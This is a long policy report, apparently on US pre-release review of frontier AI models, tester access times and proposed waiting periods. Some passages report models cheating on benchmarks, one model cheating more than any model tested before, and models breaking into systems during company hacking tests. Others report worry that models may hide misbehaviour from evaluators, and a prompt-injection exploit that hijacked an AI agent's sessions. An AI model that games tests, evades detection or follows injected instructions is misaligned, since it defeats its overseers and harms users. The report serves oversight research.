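The 13-day figure excludes much of the GPT-5.6 review, just as official review times for drugs and reactors exclude pre-application work. If discussions began before 12 June, officials and the company were in contact for at least 27 days before the public launch, close to the 30 days the order allows.

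The preview also disrupted OpenAI's plans less than it might seem, because the general release came a couple of weeks later, as Altman had told staff he hoped it would. In a television interview on launch day he described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and said that OpenAI had made "many changes", though he didn't specify any. He was content with government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next model to go more smoothly. The process was quick, but outsiders couldn't judge whether it was fair, and even OpenAI couldn't explain how officials chose the customers.

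### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, a coalition of groups on the left and right wanted it published. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials had shown large developers a preview but mostly left out open-source developers. A small company could therefore be building a model without knowing whether the framework applied to it, while its largest competitors knew.

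Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four government offices for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework itself, the names of the participating companies and the scheme's legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. They showed almost nothing except that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

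In September Protect Democracy agreed to a narrower request. On 30 October the government also withheld all 30 records it had found under that request, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

The government did have to provide an index of what it withheld. The index lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and privileged internal documents. Privilege is an odd reason to withhold finished rules that companies are supposed to follow, although some of the contents may well be properly classified. Seven pages would leave little room for procedure unless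 other documents supplement them.

The public record answers some basic questions about the scheme and leaves others open.

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those above a threshold of hacking ability | The threshold |
| Who sets the threshold? | The NSA director, after consulting others | How often it changes |
| Who tests? | CAISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Who has tested models since August |
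| How long do they have? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Whether officials can extend or pause the period |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen jointly by developer and government | The criteria and the names |
| What if officials object? | The order authorises no licence requirement | Whether the framework has a procedure |

Allen describes the framework as covering models whose code the developer doesn't release to the public, but the order's definition makes no exception for models that are released. If Allen is right, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model for anyone to download, even though a downloadable model can't be withdrawn if testers later find a problem.

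On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Nine days later Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects safety directly, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

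OpenAI and Anthropic released 11 models between 1 September and 17 November, counting every size. Released government records don't show which of them went through the framework. The first two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, came out a month after the framework was ready, so both companies had time to give officials the full 30 days. It is unclear whether they did, and OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to its own safety findings.

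### Licence, request or neither

Critics on the left and right say the arrangement amounts to licensing. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order was really setting up an involuntary approval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed it. On the left, Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, made a fuller case. It conceded that no single step amounted to a licensing system but argued that the steps together did. It also argued that OpenAI's agreement was not really voluntary, because two weeks earlier Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that resisted.

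Conner's main worry is abuse. A president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one developer's model while a rival's went on sale. He had no evidence that either had happened, but there were grounds for suspicion. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner still accepted that the action against Mythos 5 might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

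The argument that the system is unlawful is harder to test, because when a company agrees to an informal request to avoid a formal order, a judge has nothing to review. The legal website Just Security pointed out that the government would need an existing or new statute to require permits, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. But OpenAI agreed to a request, not an order that a court could strike down. The only formal act was the export-control directive, which rested on a separate law.

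Other objections are that the review does too little. Developers can decline to take part, the order doesn't let officials stop a release, and the tests cover only hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a continuing shift from general AI safety towards security against outside threats. Because the review takes place shortly before release, it also doesn't cover the incidents Conner cites as a reason for legislation, in which models broke into real systems during companies' own tests.

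Anthropic wants the government to have more formal power. On the day of the directive, it repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It was objecting to the process it had just been through, and it would benefit from rules that bound its competitors equally. Still, its request that Congress create a proper government veto is notable, because it had more reason than any other company to resent one.

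Officials can point to the order's disclaimer of licensing, and no law required OpenAI to hold a preview. The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, so it didn't strictly prevent Commerce from using export controls ten days later. The directive can be legally reconciled with the order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The government also showed some restraint, since the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and GPT-5.6 came out about when Altman had hoped.

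The officials' account is a much weaker description of how companies behave. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. OpenAI didn't want the limited preview, but accepted it two weeks after its rival lost its best products overnight, and described the end of the preview as a green light. For OpenAI in June, the request worked as a permission requirement, although the law didn't make it one.

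The two criticisms can both be right, because the pressure to comply comes mostly from the threat of government action outside the scheme. A developer that expects Commerce to leave it alone can treat the 30 days as optional, while one on bad terms with the administration has to treat them as compulsory. Published rules wouldn't remove the threat of an export-control letter, but they would make unequal treatment easier to see.

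### The four questions for the AI reviews

The reviews in June and July led to changes. Two Anthropic models were unavailable for weeks, one of which returned with a new classifier, and Altman credited the talks with "many changes" to GPT-5.6. It is less clear how much the changes improved safety, since the only one described in detail blocked something that older models could already do. There is no public way to tell whether officials refused or altered any of the models released since August.

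Reviewers also saw evidence that was not selected by the developer. The Amazon report came from outside Anthropic, and CAISI ran its own tests on both companies' models. The classified benchmarks should also help, because a developer can't train a model to pass a test it hasn't seen. How much they help depends on how much officials share, since the order lets them pass assessments to developers where appropriate. Secrecy also prevents developers from checking whether the tests are any good.

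The signs on staffing are mixed. The government dealt with both cases at once in the second half of June, but it relied on the companies for help. OpenAI stationed experts in Washington, and Anthropic promised staff to work beside the testers and a share of its computing power for government research. This help speeds up reviews, much as audits did at the NRC, but it also makes the reviewers dependent on the companies they review. The order relies on existing budgets. Whether officials could keep up with a month as busy as September depends on how many testers they have and how many models pass the secret threshold.

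While the framework is secret, outsiders can't know what happens when the 30 days run out. The order would let the developer go ahead, but Commerce could send another letter the same day if its legal theory holds up. The framework may let officials extend the period or record an objection, or it may give them no further options.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggested keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a general screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. By the same reasoning, the government could publish the time limits and the rules for extending them, which would give hackers very little help. NOPSEMA and the FDA both publish theirs, and companies still can't predict which parts of an application the reviewers will examine most closely.

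## How long outside testers get with a new AI model

Outside testers usually get between a few days and three weeks with a new frontier model before its release. Among the cases with published figures since the start of 2025, the British government's testers had the shortest time, three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The 30 days in the June 2026 order would have been more than testers usually get. Testers can run automated benchmarks in that time and make a fair attempt at breaking a model's safeguards, but a proper trial with human volunteers takes longer.

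Outsiders do only a small part of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 itself, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The same few organisations do most of the outside work. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models handle long tasks without help. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio tests whether a model's knowledge of biology could be misused, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test for their governments. OpenAI used three of these organisations, Irregular, CAISI and AISI, to test GPT-5.5's hacking ability.

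### Access times since 2025

| Model and release date | Tester | Time | What the tester had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | About a week | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | AISI | Under a week | An early version |
| | Apollo Research | Under a week | – |
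| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early and final versions, with reasoning text |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days | – |
| | CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – |
| | CAISI | One week | – |
| | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two successive versions |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jun 2026 (preview) | METR | Not published | Final version, a "railfree" version and reasoning text |
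| Claude Opus 5.5, Sep 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |

A dash means the published accounts give no detail. The last two rows and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from METR's own reports. The other figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who used an AI model to collect them from system cards and testers' reports and checked only some of the entries. Many models had outside testing of unknown length, so these figures may not be typical. The two figures for o3 may agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

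A week of access can include much less than a week of testing. CAISI spent at least two or three days of its week with Opus 4.5 attacking the model, but Anthropic didn't say how the rest was spent. Developers also often give testers an unfinished model. Like the FDA's rolling review, this lets testing start earlier, but testers may have to repeat their work when the model changes.

The best record of outside testing in practice is METR's diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025, access to the model's written reasoning on the 5th, and a second version on the 7th. It learned on the 11th that the second version was final, and on the 12th that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. Its published results for the finished model date from after the bug notice,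 so most of them probably represent a few days' work out of the two weeks.

The last column matters as much as the number of days. Testers read the reasoning text, which a model writes out before it answers, for signs that the model is cheating or holding back. Safeguards matter because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. Anthropic needed a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards, to measure how capable the model was, and found that it fell well short of running a campaign by itself. METR's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 was presumably similar. For most models in the table, there's no public record of whether outsiders got a version like this.

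### The 2025 report of a cut from months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models, sometimes less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that they had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) linked the report to wider fears of a race towards powerful AI. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When asked again a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

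Outside testers did get less time, but the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the drop. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4, and hasn't said how long each expert had access. For GPT-4o, outside experts worked from early March to late June 2024, including about six weeks after the launch. Short access also began before the newspaper reported it. In September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length.

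Outside testers haven't gone back to getting months of access since then. METR's time has grown a little, from about a week in early 2025 to two or three weeks in the later cases with a published figure. Government testers' time hasn't grown, and AISI got three days with Opus 4.6 ten months after the Financial Times report. The main change in 2026 was that companies sometimes delayed the public release and kept testing in the meantime, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

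### Automated tests take hours or days

An automated benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results by computer. Most of the tasks can run at the same time, so more computing power shortens the work almost in proportion. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on the 89 tasks of one coding benchmark 15 times each, for a total of 1,335 attempts. It spread the attempts over three batches at different times to even out random variation.

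METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted 170 tasks and had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Preparing the tasks was the slow part, since METR mostly got its human times by paying contractors to do them, but it can do that work before a model arrives.

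People also have to check the results. Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding the hidden answers, and METR counts those attempts as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and METR's staff confirmed that 14 of those were cheating. Counting the cheating as success would have made little difference, because the model's time horizon would still have been under four hours.

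METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

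More computing power wouldn't have helped much, because testers were running out of useful tests. Anthropic had the same problem in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one hacking benchmark and the company concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Stronger models need longer tasks, and running more copies can't speed up a single task that takes an agent two days. METR (2026) used just five tasks in its ten business days with Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget.

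Writing new tasks is probably now the slowest part of automated testing. More staff can speed this up, but only if they start well before the next model arrives.

### Breaking safeguards takes days or weeks

Red-teamers, experts who try to break a model's safeguards, work by hand. They try a request, see how the model refuses, reword it and try again. A few days are enough to find the obvious weaknesses. OpenAI planned two weeks of this testing for GPT-5.6 Sol during its preview.

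Extra testers help, as do AI tools that try thousands of variations, but no amount of red-teaming shows that a safeguard can't be broken. Amazon's researchers got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards despite thousands of hours of testing before its release. Repairs also take time, because a company that fixes a weakness has to test the new version for other weaknesses and for harmless requests that it now blocks. Extra testers don't shorten repairs much, because they can't test the new version until the fix is made.

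Tests of what an expert can do with a model take about as long. SecureBio spent eight days testing GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology. AISI tested Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network where people can practise attacks safely. Much of the work is in building the range, which AISI can reuse for the next model.

### Trials with people take weeks or months

The hardest question is whether a model helps an untrained person do something dangerous. The best way to answer it is to give the model to a random half of a group of novices and see whether they do better than the others. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

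The research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them attempt tasks modelling the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, notably growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but the cell-growing result was not statistically significant either.

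By the time the results came out in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both replaced their mid-2025 models several times. More money would remove little of that delay. Organisers can recruit volunteers in advance, run more benches side by side and hire more people to mark the results, but they can't make cells grow faster or teach a beginner laboratory technique in an afternoon. A trial that takes a whole summer lasts longer than the average gap between main releases at either company.

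Developers run shorter tests before a release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and at least one team consisted of experts on the subject. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

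This exercise is quick because it uses people's opinions instead of a comparison group. Participants and graders had to guess how the participants would have done without the model, and someone who has just spent two days working with it may not judge that well. The low feasibility scores are more convincing because they don't depend on that guess.

Another shortcut is to rely on earlier models. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that isn't its most capable, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. It judged Opus 5's biological risk largely by comparing it with Mythos 5. METR went further by projecting its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results six months ahead. It concluded that if progress stayed on trend, OpenAI's next models would also pose little risk of the kinds it had studied. Like the Australian system of revised safety cases, this approach can miss a series of small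 changes that add up to a large one. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't crossed the biology threshold, but doubted that the method would give warning before a later model did.

### Did the testers have enough time?

Two published norms suggest that outside testers got too little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of serious risk. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has the same figure for substantially new systems. None of the periods in the table reached 20 business days. The American order's 30 days include 20 to 22 business days, so officials would only just meet the norm if they started on the first day.

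Apollo Research received one version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second version two days later. Apollo thought the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Anthropic had also admitted that AISI and Apollo got "fairly short notice" for Sonnet 4.5 a few months earlier.

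Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing the model and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with that model, but warned that teams working to tight deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A regulator on the same timetable could end up accepting such changes too.

METR's objections are mostly about access. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurances about how the model had been trained and couldn't check them. With GPT-5.6, it was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported some of the model's misbehaviour, but worried that later models might simply get better at avoiding detection. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal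 systems, so four more weeks with the finished model wouldn't settle the question.

The terms of access also limit what testers can publish. METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI had to approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information and that the public shouldn't treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

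METR has also tried separating its work from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, with access to the models' raw reasoning. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, lists a second exercise from August to October. Reviews like these don't delay launches, and they cover models the companies already use internally. But a company could release a new model the day after the review ends.

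### What outside tests have changed

Few public cases show an outside tester changing a release. OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on the day METR published its report, although METR had no robust measurement of the model. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, METR's findings on that model were consistent with the company's own, so they gave Anthropic no reason to wait. The closest case to a changed launch is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI altered during talks with officials, though the company's chief executive didn't specify how.

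Outside tests have led to repairs more often than to delays. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. By combining the flaws with a trick that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions, the testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, which customers were already using.

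The most serious finding of 2026 also came late. On 24 July, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in Opus 5 as "very low". By the time it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it had raised its assessment for its models to "low". According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, it did so because of a series of incidents during its own hacking tests, which it had disclosed in the meantime. Some of the evidence came from tests that had already taken place, so a longer wait before release would have helped only if somebody had gone back and read the records.

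## Proposals for a fixed review period for AI models

In the second half of 2026, several researchers and the head of one AI company proposed that developers should have to wait a set time before making full use of a new frontier model. The proposed waits range from ten days to about nine months. METR has had more than ten days to evaluate some models, and nine months is long enough for four main releases at the current pace of OpenAI or Anthropic. The proposals also differ in what companies could not do during the wait, and only some would let a regulator refuse permission.

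### Amodei's waiting period

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the release of a frontier model blocked or reversed if it failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to go with that idea. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

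The outline has five elements. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the model. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Finally, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The outline gives a number only for this waiting period.

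The proposed review period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The wait would only stop a company's researchers from using a new model to build the next one. The company could sell the model on the first day. The wait therefore covers some of the risk from internal use, which a review before public release misses, but staff could still use the model for other work.

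The wait would also end after 60 days even if testers had not finished, and researchers could then start using the model unless the agency had extended the period or used its separate power to block it. Still, 60 days include more than 40 business days, twice what the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for outside testing.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. That is ten business days, the same as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 and half the European norm. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, interpreted the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

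### What the wait would add

The table applies the I + T formula, in which work on each model starts only after the wait on the last one ends, to the average interval of 66 days at OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence.

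| Wait | Interval under I + T | Main models a year | Forecast delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 days | 5.5 | – |
| 14 days | 80 days | 4.6 | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days | 2.9 | 126 days |
| 90 days | 156 days | 2.3 | – |

The two 126-day figures match by coincidence. One is the time between two releases, and the other is the total delay over the period until superintelligence.

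I + T overstates the effect of Amodei's rule because the company could start its next model at once, and its researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the capabilities that worry him. Under I + T, six waits of 60 days would add 360 days, nearly three times the forecast delay, and six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Häggström thinks the 14-day offer is hopelessly inadequate, and the forecast of 37 days makes it look weaker still.

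*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the same forecasting model and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The two analyses aren't independent, so their agreement adds little confidence, but the delays in both are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

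Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to January. In the forecasting model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly low. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which the forecast doesn't measure.

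### Longer waits and different clocks

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes the fixed review period that is easiest to verify. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For ten days, perhaps rising to 90 in later years, staff could use that version only for safety testing. An auditor could release one named model early in an emergency, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage.

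Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so a developer could not secretly swap the model during the waiting period. But a repair also changes the fingerprint. annawang lists several possible starting points for the period, including any earlier version similar enough to the final one. The starting point would determine whether a company that fixed a fault on day nine had to begin the wait again, and a rule that restarted it would discourage late repairs.

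annawang also considered making the next model wait, as in the I + T formula, and rejected it. Developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in training methods would pile up behind the gate and arrive all at once.

Other proposals use much longer lags. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, as a stopgap, that companies should do AI research only with models at least six months old. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a lag of about nine months. At the present pace of releases, researchers would use a model about four main releases behind the newest.

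| Proposal | Length | Start of the wait | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | 14 days | End of training | Research to improve later models |
| Amodei's outline law | 60–90 days, extendable | End of training | Research to improve later models |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing the fingerprint | All internal use except safety testing |
| Westover | 6 months | Completion of the model | AI research |
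| Lifland and colleagues | About 9 months | End of training | AI research |

All five proposals restrict what a company does with a model internally, whereas the 30-day period in the June executive order comes before a release. An inspector would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, though the two often use the same methods. A company that defined safety work loosely could avoid much of the wait.

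### A clock or a judgement

The alternative to a fixed wait is a safety case. Westover opposes relying on safety cases for now because nobody knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

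An approval requirement tied to bad test results would also give companies a reason not to run tests that might reveal problems. It would not prevent theft either, because a company with poor security can lose its methods or its model to a foreign government before it asks for approval.

Lifland agrees that contested judgements are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. In an August proposal, he and his colleagues describe a limit on risk, judged by outside assessors, as the ideal rule once governments are ready for it. Their example is 1% existential risk a month. Nobody can measure such a risk today, and METR could not even produce a robust estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could handle.

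Westover's argument is strongest for the risk that a model escapes human control. It is weaker for hacking, where testers can check whether a model breaks into a test system. A regulator could reasonably use a fixed wait for loss of control and a power to refuse release for hacking, since a fixed wait alone can delay a release but not block it.

### The checkpoints in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* proposes spreading the decisions over a model's whole development. Its scheme follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft, and would start when a company plans to train a model with more computing power than a set threshold.

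| Stage | What happens | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures and authorises training. | Delays the start, unless the company applies while it is busy with an earlier model |
| During training | The regulator sets line-by-line requirements for release. The company plans an experiment to meet each one. | None |
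| After training | The company runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements. | Delays release |
| Approval | The regulator issues a card stating how the company may deploy the model, with instructions for keeping it safe. | Little, if the conditions are already agreed |
| After release | The company keeps up the required safety and security measures. | None |

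The middle stage of the process adds no time, because reviewers and the company agree on the tests during training. The FDA did much the same when it told vaccine developers in advance what their trials would have to show. The stage after training would be the bottleneck, and its length would depend on the slowest test the regulator requires. Automated tests would fit inside the weeks companies already spend on safety work before a launch. A trial with untrained volunteers, like the one Active Site ran in 2025, would take a summer.

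Only the first gate could slow the development of the next model. If the regulator authorised each training run on its own merits, projects could overlap as they do now, and the tests after training would delay every release without lengthening the interval between releases. If it refused to authorise a new run until the previous model had passed its tests, the I + T formula would apply.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges several problems. A company might use a model internally without approval, the computing threshold might pick out the wrong models, and nobody has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them. Anthropic also saw the problem with computing thresholds in its June 2026 policy proposal. The proposal would start with computing power and later switch to measured capabilities, because dangerous models will probably need less computing over time, according to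 The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Approving a model before training is harder than approving an aircraft design, because a manufacturer can calculate how a wing will behave before building it, but a developer can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* suggests testing partly trained versions to find out how predictable progress is. If progress proved unpredictable, the regulator would have little basis for authorising training and would need the power to stop it midway.

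### Time limits in existing law

Existing laws set deadlines for developers, whereas a fixed review period would set one for the regulator. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident.

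The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, works in a similar way. A developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, and may in some cases send the full version up to 15 business days later. Developers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. A developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval to launch a model, but the Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

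These rules add almost no delay, since a company can write the report while it prepares the release, but they can't prevent a bad release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add risk reports at least every six months and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. Two or three main models could come out between reports. It also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

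A draft Senate bill would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. Amodei opposes overriding state laws and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

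### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, whose studies linked FDA deadlines to later safety problems, has also examined with Carson Ezell whether approval regulation would suit AI. Under this kind of regulation, a product needs a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, they concluded that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI poorly.

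An AI model is hard to define as a product for review. A drug is approved for a stated use, and patients take the same substance that was tested in the trial. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after approval. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes made a new product before it could start any review period.

The harms of AI are also uncertain in a way that drug side effects usually aren't. Drug reviewers may not know how often a drug damages the liver, but they know to check for it, and a large enough trial gives them a rate. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell point to Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't attach probabilities to outcomes or even list them all. More testing time would help little if the testers didn't know what to test for.

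Some AI risks could also extend beyond a model's users. A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, so a trial on volunteers samples the right population. A model that writes self-spreading malware would hurt people who had never used it, and a trial with a few hundred users would not reveal that harm. Responsibility is shared among the companies that train, adapt and sell a model, so it is not obvious which of them should apply for approval.

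Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. They expect regulators to learn from other forms of AI regulation first, and they expect better testing methods to remove some of the obstacles. Their objections are also stronger for some risks than for others. Hacking ability is fairly easy to define and test, and a regulator could approve a particular version of a model with particular safeguards. American officials did something close to this informally with GPT-5.6 in June and July. A general finding that a model is "safe" has no such limits and would be a poor basis for a license.

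### Delay and who can afford it

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that AI development cycles last months, so a review would keep useful products from people. The FDA's history partly supports him, since faster drug reviews probably led to many more years of life saved than lost.

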